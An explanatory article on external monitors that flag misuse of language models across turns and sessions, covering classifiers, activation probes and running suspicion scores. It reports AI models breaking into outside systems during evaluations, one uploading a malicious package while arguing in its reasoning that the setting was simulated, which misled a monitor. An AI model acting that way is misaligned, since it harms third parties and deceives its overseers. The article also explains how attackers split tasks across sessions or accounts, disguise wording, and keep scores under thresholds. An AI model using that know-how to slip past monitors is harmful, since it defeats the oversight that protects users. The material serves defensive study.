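# External Monitors That Track Language Model Conversations Across Turns and Sessions

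## What an external monitor is

An external monitor is a system, separate from a deployed language model, that reads the model's traffic and flags or stops harmful use. This traffic consists of users' messages, the model's answers, and any tool calls the model makes, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. Some monitors are small classifiers, while others are full language models instructed to look for misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) write that developers typically protect a model with two layers of defence, first safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse, and then an external monitor. They call safety training brittle because researchers have found many ways around it.

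Besides backing up refusals, a monitor can record what a user has asked for and obtained, within one conversation or across many. The model usually has no such record because of how it gets its input.

### What the model has in front of it

A language model retains nothing between one answer and the next. When a user sends a message, the surrounding software passes the model a block of text, called the context window, and the model produces its reply from that text and its trained weights. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to a working memory. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. At each new turn, the window holds all the earlier messages and replies plus the new message. Anthropic's Messages API is stateless, so software built on Claude normally sends the whole conversation again with every request.

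A session is one continuous conversation, and a new session normally starts without the text of earlier ones. Even within a session, the model can lose access to early text. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest text when the context window fills up, and a feature called compaction replaces early parts of a long conversation with a summary. The largest Claude context windows hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so this affects long automated tasks far more than short chats.

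Some products add stored memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps among the sources ChatGPT can draw on. Because this memory is designed to personalise answers, it is a poor log of what each user has asked for. It does not retain every detail, users can switch it off, and temporary chats do not add to it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one exception with a safety purpose, called "safety summaries". These are short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. A separate model writes the notes, which give the answering model more context for deciding whether to refuse. They are not an external monitor,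 because the answering model still decides what to do with them.

Providers group sessions by account, the identity a user logs in with. An account doesn't always correspond to one person, because someone may have several accounts and hundreds of employees may share a company account.

### Harmless questions and a harmful whole

Decomposition means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a mild example in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. Someone asks a chatbot about the security features of concert tickets, and in other sessions asks about printing images at home, photographs for online listings, and resale sites. These questions may all support a single plan to sell fake concert tickets, but they differ in topic and wording, so a search for similar text might never link them.

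The four questions may also be innocent. People who worry about fraud ask about security features, and people clearing out a garage photograph things to sell. One honest person could ask all four questions. For example, a fan who can no longer go to a concert might want to check that her second-hand ticket is genuine before passing it on, have to print it at home, and need a picture for the resale site. People routinely split a project into separate questions when they use chatbots. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robotics project, with separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They warn that a defence that collects past questions can combine unrelated ones into what looks like harmful intent. They had no access to production logs, so they could not measure how common malicious splitting is among real users.

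Pramod and colleagues state the idea formally. Let $h$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests. The requests together accomplish $h$, and no single one does:

$$\bigcup_{i} q_i \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The probability of $h$ is close to zero given only the latest message, but close to one given the whole conversation so far. With the ticket questions, a monitor can never get close to certainty, because the fan and the forger can send identical messages. Much of the difficulty of monitoring comes from cases like this.

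Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that Claude typically cannot verify what people claim about themselves or their intentions. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and asking which reply would be best given all of them, so that an answer is more like a policy than an individual choice. For a question about photographing things for a listing, the best policy is to answer. This exercise can also help when users split a harmful task into chunks, as the document points out, but only if some chunk is dangerous enough to withhold from everybody, and none of the ticket questions is. To stop the forger one message at a time, the model would have to turn away many people with innocent reasons for asking. The constitution does not ask for this, and it says Claude is "not the only safeguard against misuse".

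In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much it matters whether a model sees a harmful task whole or in pieces. They split two goals, making a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, into pieces. Nine models received the same pieces all in a single prompt, one after another within a session, or each in a fresh session. A language model checked the combined outputs against a list of components and counted a run as successful if they included at least half of it. Over 1,080 runs, average success rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% across turns and 37.4% across sessions, and refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces were spread out. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general rate, and some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. Still, the task stayed the same while the amount visible to the model changed, which is fairly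 direct evidence that models decide whether to refuse based on what they can see.

Seeing the full session is not enough either. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports that models that look robust on isolated prompts can fail quickly and reproducibly as a structured dialogue progresses.

### The four parts of a monitor

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three components and add a threshold, which makes four things to specify:

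- The view is the part of the conversation that the monitor reads. It may be the latest message only, or everything so far, and it may leave out one side, such as the model's replies.
- The cadence fixes when the monitor looks, for instance at every message or only at the model's messages.
- The scoring function turns the view into a number for how suspicious the conversation is. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10.
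- The threshold is the score at which the monitor flags. The operator chooses it, largely according to how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

Put together, these determine the moment of the first flag:

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{\, t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta \,\}$$

$C$ is the set of points at which the monitor computes a score, $\sigma_t$ is the score at point $t$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. If no score reaches $\theta$, the monitor never flags. Each point is a single message. Pramod and colleagues call this a turn, though "turn" more commonly means the user's message and the reply together.

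Suppose all four ticket questions arrive in one session, and a monitor scores each one before the reply goes out. The scores in this table are invented to show how the monitor works.

| Question | Score if the view is this message only | Score if the view is the session so far |
|---|---|---|
| Security features of tickets | 3 | 3 |
| Printing images at home | 1 | 4 |
| Photographs for a listing | 1 | 5 |
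| Resale sites | 1 | 7 |

With a threshold of 6, a monitor that reads one message at a time never flags, while a monitor that reads the whole session flags at the question about resale sites. By then the user already has the answers about security features and printing, which a forger needs most; the names of resale sites are public. An operator who wants an earlier flag can lower the threshold to 4. The monitor then flags at the question about printing, but it also flags everyone else who has asked about ticket holograms and printers in the same afternoon. At a threshold of 8, it flags nobody. How often the monitor reads the session matters just as much as the threshold. A monitor that reads it only after it has ended would reach the same score of 7, but the user would already have all four answers.

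Three measures describe how well such a choice works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate. Precision also depends on the proportion of forgers among the people asking about tickets. A benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic does, so Pramod and colleagues report recall under a cap on the false-positive rate and make no claim about precision in deployment.

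### What the record covers and what it contains

The right-hand column of the table assumes that the monitor still has the earlier questions. Conversation-level state is whatever a monitor carries from turn to turn within one session, and it suffices as long as the user stays in that session. If the user asks the four questions in four sessions, a monitor that starts afresh each time sees each question alone, as in the left-hand column. Pramod and colleagues similarly argue that when a task is spread over several AI agents, watching each agent's conversation separately is no better than reading one message at a time.

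Recovering the higher scores requires user-level state, which is whatever the monitor carries across the sessions of one account, organisation or group of linked accounts. Isak and Dressman attach their record to a user ID. They reason that the record has to follow the attacker, because the attacker can build on earlier conversations while the model starts each one from nothing. They assume that the attacker keeps to one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) drops this assumption and considers an attacker who opens new accounts at will and gives each one a subtask that looks benign. A standard monitor judges only one current context, which contains little evidence of such an attack, and the record of a single account contains little as well.

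The record could be a transcript, a running score or a checklist, depending on what the monitor is meant to establish. A suspicion score estimates what the user seems to want, while an extraction state records how much of a restricted body of information the user has already obtained. Isak and Dressman call this a distinction between intent and capability. They argue that most detection work is about whether an attacker wants to do something harmful, and they would rather ask "has this attacker accumulated the components of something harmful?"

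The level of suspicion may not match the extraction state at all. Suppose one user says he wants to forge concert tickets, and the model refuses him four times. Suspicion is very high, but he has obtained nothing. Another user says she is preparing a school talk on ticket fraud and gets four full answers. Suspicion stays low, although the extraction state shows that she has every component. A monitor that doesn't read the model's replies can't distinguish these outcomes, because it has only the users' requests. Monitors that do read the replies can still react wrongly. Those that Pramod and colleagues tested often flagged conversations in which the model had refused.

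Isak and Dressman favour tracking extraction because a user can easily reword a request, whereas answers and tool results are much harder to disguise. This seems right for a determined attacker, but tracking extraction doesn't distinguish the forger from the fan with the spare ticket, who gets the same four answers and therefore has the same extraction state. Someone also has to list the components in advance, and for fake tickets the list would have to treat advice on photographing a listing as a component of fraud. Isak and Dressman keep intent as a separate signal, so that an operator can decide how much weight to give each signal before anyone acts on a flag.

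## Where the monitor sits and what it reads

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why drain cleaner is corrosive. In a service with every kind of check, an input check reads her message before the model starts replying. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. As the words appear on her screen, an output check scores the text so far and can cut it off mid-sentence. The service logs the completed exchange. Minutes or months later, a program or a person may search the log for misuse that the earlier checks missed.

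Her question should pass all of these. A request for help with a chemical weapon should fail the input check. If its wording gets it through, the output check can still stop the answer when it turns into instructions. The log may also reveal the misuse, but only after the user has the answer.

### Before or after the answer

Inline monitoring checks an answer while the model produces it, so the provider can stop it. Asynchronous monitoring checks the answer after delivery, when the provider can stop only later use. If a nightly review links the four ticket questions, the provider can only close the forger's account. Later review is still useful when a harmful project takes many requests, because a flag after the third request can let the provider block the rest. An inline check has to finish before the user notices a delay, whereas a later review has time to use a larger model and read the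 whole conversation.

Even an inline check can let part of an answer through, since the user keeps whatever appeared before the score crossed the threshold. Engineering mistakes make this worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which one participant seemed to have beaten the monitor completely. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the surrounding software had a fault and delivered up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after each flag.

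Tool calls are easier to stop cleanly. To run a command or send an email, a model writes a request that other software carries out, so a monitor can check the request first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this during tests of the company's models. When a model tries to break out of its testing environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

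Anthropic built this after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cyber security evaluations. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reports that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a task that long, even a slow alarm can prevent most of the damage, though it would not stop the first bad action. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

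A review months later can't do even that. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe the design that the company built its later inline monitors on. It starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. (This is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) For chemical weapons, the rules allow content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, which covers the student with the drain cleaner. They block content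 such as how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune two classifiers on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

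The input classifier reads only the user's side. The output classifier reads only the model's answer and has to judge it before it is finished. Let $t_{1:T}$ be the tokens of a complete answer and $y$ its label, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

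The sum penalises the classifier for wrong predictions at every token, so it learns to predict early how an answer will turn out. The first term is the ordinary next-word training loss of a language model, which keeps fine-tuning from changing the model too much. In use, the service stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively participated. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a lower bound of about 3,200, and submitted 113 reports. No report got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model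 gives. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either by softening a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length.

That prototype was unusable as a product because it blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The better-known figures for refusals and computation come from a later system with smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons only. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. (Both this paper and its successor count a blocked exchange as a refusal, although the classifier makes the decision.) On automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked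 this later system. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of production traffic.

On a sample of the participants' queries, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

### Judging an answer with its conversation

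Each of these classifiers reads half of an exchange, and sometimes neither half alone is enough to show that the exchange is harmful. An answer such as "use twice as much of the first as of the second" is meaningless without the message in which the user named the two things. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this. Some scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, so the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to answer in disguised wording that the output classifier could not interpret without the question.

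Such tricks often make the model's answers worse. When the researchers tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Losses like these are a problem for an attacker who wants reliable technical instructions, but the researchers expect attackers to find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the conversation that led to it. It first reads the user's message alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and disguised words are easier to interpret next to the request that introduced them. The researchers didn't have to train a classifier specially for this, because their existing input classifier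 worked when they gave it the answer as well.

They compared the exchange classifier with the older pair by paying people to attack both, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few cases, since two more discoveries against the exchange classifier would have made the rates almost equal. The time needed also suggests an improvement. Against the older pair, attackers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average by their own account. Against the exchange classifier they found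 one, after 100 hours.

The explanation for the result is convincing in any case, because a classifier that reads both the question and the answer has more information than one that reads only one of them. But the classifier starts afresh with each session, so it can't link questions that the forger asks in different sessions. It also used about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model had to read every answer.

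### A cheap check before a costly one

Most traffic is as harmless as the student's question, so running the best available classifier on all of it wastes computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a cascade, in which a smaller classifier that needs about a third as much computing comes first. It reads everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to the second classifier, which is the only one that can block. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one uses some extra computing but does not interrupt the user. The discussion of false alarms covers the precision of such successive stages.

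The arithmetic is simple. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first costs about 0.33. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is

$$0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43.$$

The first stage makes up about 77% of that total, so an operator who wants to lower it further has to reduce the first stage's contribution. Sending fewer cases to the second stage would hardly help.

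The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The researchers had also updated the second-stage classifier and made it more efficient, which alone would have cut compute threefold, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two. Paid attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, five in about 569,000 queries, and none of their jailbreaks worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

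### Reading the model's activations

To make the first stage almost free, the researchers stopped using a separate language model for it. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, called activations, which encode what it has picked up about the text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The model computes them anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own sum:

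$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big).$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token $t$, $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

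Training such a probe is awkward, because the label belongs to the whole exchange. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. A standard loss would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing is wrong with it. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, and weight each position by how harmful the averaged score $\bar z_t$ makes it look:

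$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. This is appropriate because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer to the user.

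The probe did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, when both were tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, but the probe raised more false alarms on innocent scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

In the final system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads them, and the two raw scores are combined:

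$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic ran this for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have blocked 0.05%. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. These are the figures for the four systems:

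| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported of these results. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses. The first column measures compute relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds a little under 1%, though the two older systems were not identical.

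The robustness figure in the last row is based on a single discovery, and one more would have put the final system slightly behind the exchange classifier. The paper compares the final system's blocking rate of 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, but the paper's own version of the older pair already had a rate of only 0.073%. Both systems in the middle rows blocked less than the final system.

### Where probes fall short

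Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini, its own model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on requests for help with cyber attacks, and read only the users' input. Their cascade works a little differently from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and the probe decides the clear cases in both directions by itself:

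$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if it lies between} \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

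The main finding is that probes can fail badly on input unlike their training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of harmful requests buried in very long prompts, many of them close to a million tokens. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a few harmful lines among thousands of lines of ordinary code barely changed the result. A redesigned probe, which scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%.

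The redesigned probe missed more attacks in conversations that turn harmful gradually. Kramár and colleagues generated dialogues that start with innocent questions about security and escalate over several turns. On short single requests, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had each missed 8.6% of attacks. On the escalating dialogues, Flash missed 13.5% and the probe 26.3%. Flash also raised more false alarms, flagging about 20% of the similar dialogues that stayed innocent, compared with 11% for the probe. A first stage that uses little compute may therefore be weakest on the conversations where tracking what happened over several turns matters most. A later stage can't catch these attacks if the probe doesn't pass them on.

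### Who can read what

Text is the easiest material to monitor because a text monitor works with any model, and a human reviewer can check its output by reading the same text. Tool calls show what a model is doing, which may be more informative than what it writes about its plans. Reading activations takes little compute, but people can't read them directly. A probe trained on one model's activations works only on that model, so a provider has to train a new probe for each new model it releases.

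What an organisation can monitor depends on which part of the service it runs.

| Who | Messages and answers | Tool calls | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All traffic to the models it serves | Can read the requests, and can block those its own software carries out | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Traffic it hosts | Same as the provider, for traffic it hosts | Only if it controls the software that runs the model |
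| Application builder | Its own application's traffic | Can block any call its own software carries out | Not through a provider's interface, but yes if it runs an open model itself |

The provider has the widest view, but an application builder often knows more about what a request means. A security tester may send the same commands to their own server that a criminal sends to a stranger's, and only someone with a list of permitted targets can tell them apart. Anthropic's guidance for outside organisations that test its models reflects this. It asks that those using their own software continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and give the monitor the limits of the exercise. The provider cannot see that network traffic.

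Generally released Claude models come with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time. Anthropic reduces these safeguards for some testers and early customers, who need to measure what the model can do or use it for defensive work. Their own monitors may be the only ones running.

### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can judge only the traffic it receives, and an organisation may be wrong about what it sends. After OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. The first search had missed this incident because it did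 not cover those transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a cascade. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, though it depends on the first stage detecting signs of internet access.

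The blocking classifiers also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological weapons classifiers for this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so no later stage could detect that the earlier ones were missing.

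Anthropic could partly make up for the gap because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Luckily, the gap seems to have done little harm. But it lasted eleven months at a company that had published two papers on these classifiers, and the risk report acknowledges that other such gaps are now more likely to exist.

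An operator may also review only a sample of traffic to save money. If it reads one transcript in ten, it has at most a 10% chance of catching an incident that appears in a single transcript. According to a blog post on ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's offline monitors sample different kinds of internal traffic at different rates and cover one kind in full, the output of common agent software when the model uses extended reasoning.

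### When the monitor and the model make the same mistakes

Claude Opus 4.6 monitors that fully covered traffic, so one Claude model is checking the work of others. This is practical for providers because their own models are at hand and the traffic never has to leave the company. But two models with similar training may have the same weaknesses, and a request that fools the monitored model would then have a good chance of fooling the monitor.

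Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different monitors gave to the same jailbreak attempts. Two external classifiers, both built on Anthropic models, agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the small external classifier. This is probably why adding a probe helped more than adding another classifier. The probe read the activations of a Claude model and learned from the same kind of training examples, so changing what the monitor reads reduced the overlap even within one model family. The comparison did not include a classifier built on another company's model, so it can't show how much more an operator would gain from one.

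When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins, its live blocking monitors caught that behaviour reliably. A newer set of offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident with Claude Mythos 5. In that run, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this claim as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

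The shared model family may have made the monitor more likely to accept the argument, but the test doesn't establish that, and a monitor from another developer might have accepted it too. Another Anthropic experiment suggests that the model's reasoning itself was responsible. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when the company showed them individual tool results from the incident without the preceding text. The surrounding conversation helps an exchange classifier detect a disguised answer, but here it contained the model's own excuses, which made the evidence less clear. An operator could therefore have one monitor read the full record and another read only the actions and their results.

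## Tracking risk within one conversation

A monitor that scores the four ticket questions one at a time never reaches its threshold. To detect the risk they pose together, it has to carry information from each turn to the next. It can reread the whole transcript whenever a new message arrives, keep a single score that rises with every suspicious message, or keep a long list of numbers that a neural network has learned to update. Some monitors also hold back the model's next answer until they have checked whether it would complete something harmful when combined with what the user already has.

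### Reading the transcript again

Re-reading is the easiest of these to build. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2026) did it in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, using a small language model and carefully written instructions. Their monitor judges the user's first request alone, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. It keeps no memory of its own because it receives the earlier requests again with each new one.

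To test it, they collected 4,634 harmful tasks for chatbots, image generators and AI agents, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The best sequential monitor stopped 93% of the attacks, more than the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 or the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting cost by 90% and latency by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random harmless tasks. They conclude that guarding against decomposition this way is "surprisingly easy".

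The 87% describes a model several generations behind those now in use, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. Splitting worked particularly well on GPT-4o. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that the model's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10% when harmful agent tasks arrived in pieces. The monitor's score should stay relevant longer because the monitor reads only the user's requests. That score depends more on how well the attacks are disguised and how closely the harmless requests resemble them.

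Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, made both of these harder by simulating an attacker who adapts each question to the previous answer and by generating harmless dialogues that use the same technical vocabulary. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the sequential design missed 41% of the harmful dialogues and blocked 35% of the harmless ones. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it blocked only 10% of the harmless dialogues but missed 83% of the harmful ones. Shen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own monitor, and may have tuned its instructions less carefully than its inventors did. But the gap is so wide that the problem probably looked easy partly because the original test was easy.

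One of the harmless dialogues was about the sociology of drug trafficking. The user asked about community dynamics, then family networks across borders, then gaps in enforcement. The sequential monitor stopped the conversation at the second question. It detected the recurring subject but could not identify the answers as ordinary social science.

Long conversations can also make attacks harder to detect. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models, three of them built as safety classifiers, spotted attacks when given the whole conversation and when given only the last five turns. Three of the four had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, with the whole conversation, and the fourth did equally well. Llama Guard 4 dropped from 0.51 with five turns to 0.42 with the whole conversation. The researchers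 think harmless talk dilutes the signal, much as it did for the Gemini probe that averaged its score over very long prompts.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four messages, caught 36.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless conversations. It was then given the full conversation and judged the user's intent, the potential harm and the presence of known tricks separately. The extra text made almost no difference, as it caught 37% and wrongly flagged 3.2% when it flagged only on a majority of the three.

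A short window avoids dilution by dropping older turns. If the question about ticket holograms came six turns ago, a five-turn window no longer contains it. Re-reading the whole conversation at every turn keeps the question available, but the monitor may still miss its relevance, and the operator pays to process the same text each time.

### Keeping a running score

A running score replaces the transcript with one number:

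$$S(t) = \lambda S(t-1) + r(t).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the suspicion score of the newest message, $S(t)$ is the running score, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score carries over each turn.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a monitor flags any message that scores at least 0.5 and any conversation whose running score reaches 1.0. A user whose messages each score 0.3 never triggers the single-message rule. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the running score rises from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and then 1.01, so the monitor flags the conversation at turn 5.

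With $\lambda = 1$, earlier scores do not decay, so even very small ones add up. If every message in a harmless chat about planning a garden scores 0.02, the total reaches 1.0 at turn 50, and the chat would set off the alarm if it went on long enough. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the same chat's score levels off at 0.1.

But a monitor that forgets can miss harm that builds up slowly. If every message scores $r$, the running score approaches $r/(1-\lambda)$ and never exceeds it. It can therefore reach a threshold $\theta$ only if

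$$r > (1-\lambda)\,\theta.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a threshold of 1.0, that cut-off is 0.2. A user whose messages each score 0.19 could continue for a thousand turns without being flagged. The table gives the turn at which the running score reaches 1.0 for three users whose message scores stay constant.

| $\lambda$ | Every message scores 0.3 | Every message scores 0.1 | Every message scores 0.02 |
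|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Turn 5 | Never | Never |
| 0.95 | Turn 4 | Turn 14 | Never |
| 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 10 | Turn 50 |

The middle row looks like a good compromise only if harmless users average 0.02. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses all day might average 0.1, and the monitor would flag her at turn 14. An attacker who works slowly might also average 0.1. No value of $\lambda$ can separate two people whose messages get the same scores, so the operator has to decide how high an average score to tolerate indefinitely.

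Harmless turns mixed in with suspicious ones make $\lambda$ harder to choose. Suppose the user who scored 0.3 on every message now follows each suspicious question with an innocent one that scores 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the running score peaks at about 0.88 and the monitor never flags the conversation. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would solve this, but it would bring back the false alarm for the gardener. Dividing the total by the number of turns would avoid that false alarm, but then every innocent question would lower the average.

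A running score also ignores how messages relate to each other. Scored separately on the ten-point scale used earlier, the ticket questions get 3, 1, 1 and 1, which adds up to 6 without decay. A question about holograms that scores 3, followed by three unrelated questions that score 1 each, also adds up to 6. The monitor can distinguish these conversations only if it uses the earlier messages to compute $r(t)$, which means storing more than one number.

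*HRGuard* (2026), a system meant to stop AI models from manipulating people's relationships, uses a rule of this kind. It steps in when a single turn's score $r_t$ is high enough, when a cumulative score $c_t$ is high enough, or when a fixed trigger $h_t$ fires:

$$r_t \ge \tau_{\text{turn}} \quad\text{or}\quad c_t \ge \tau_{\text{cum}} \quad\text{or}\quad h_t = 1.$$

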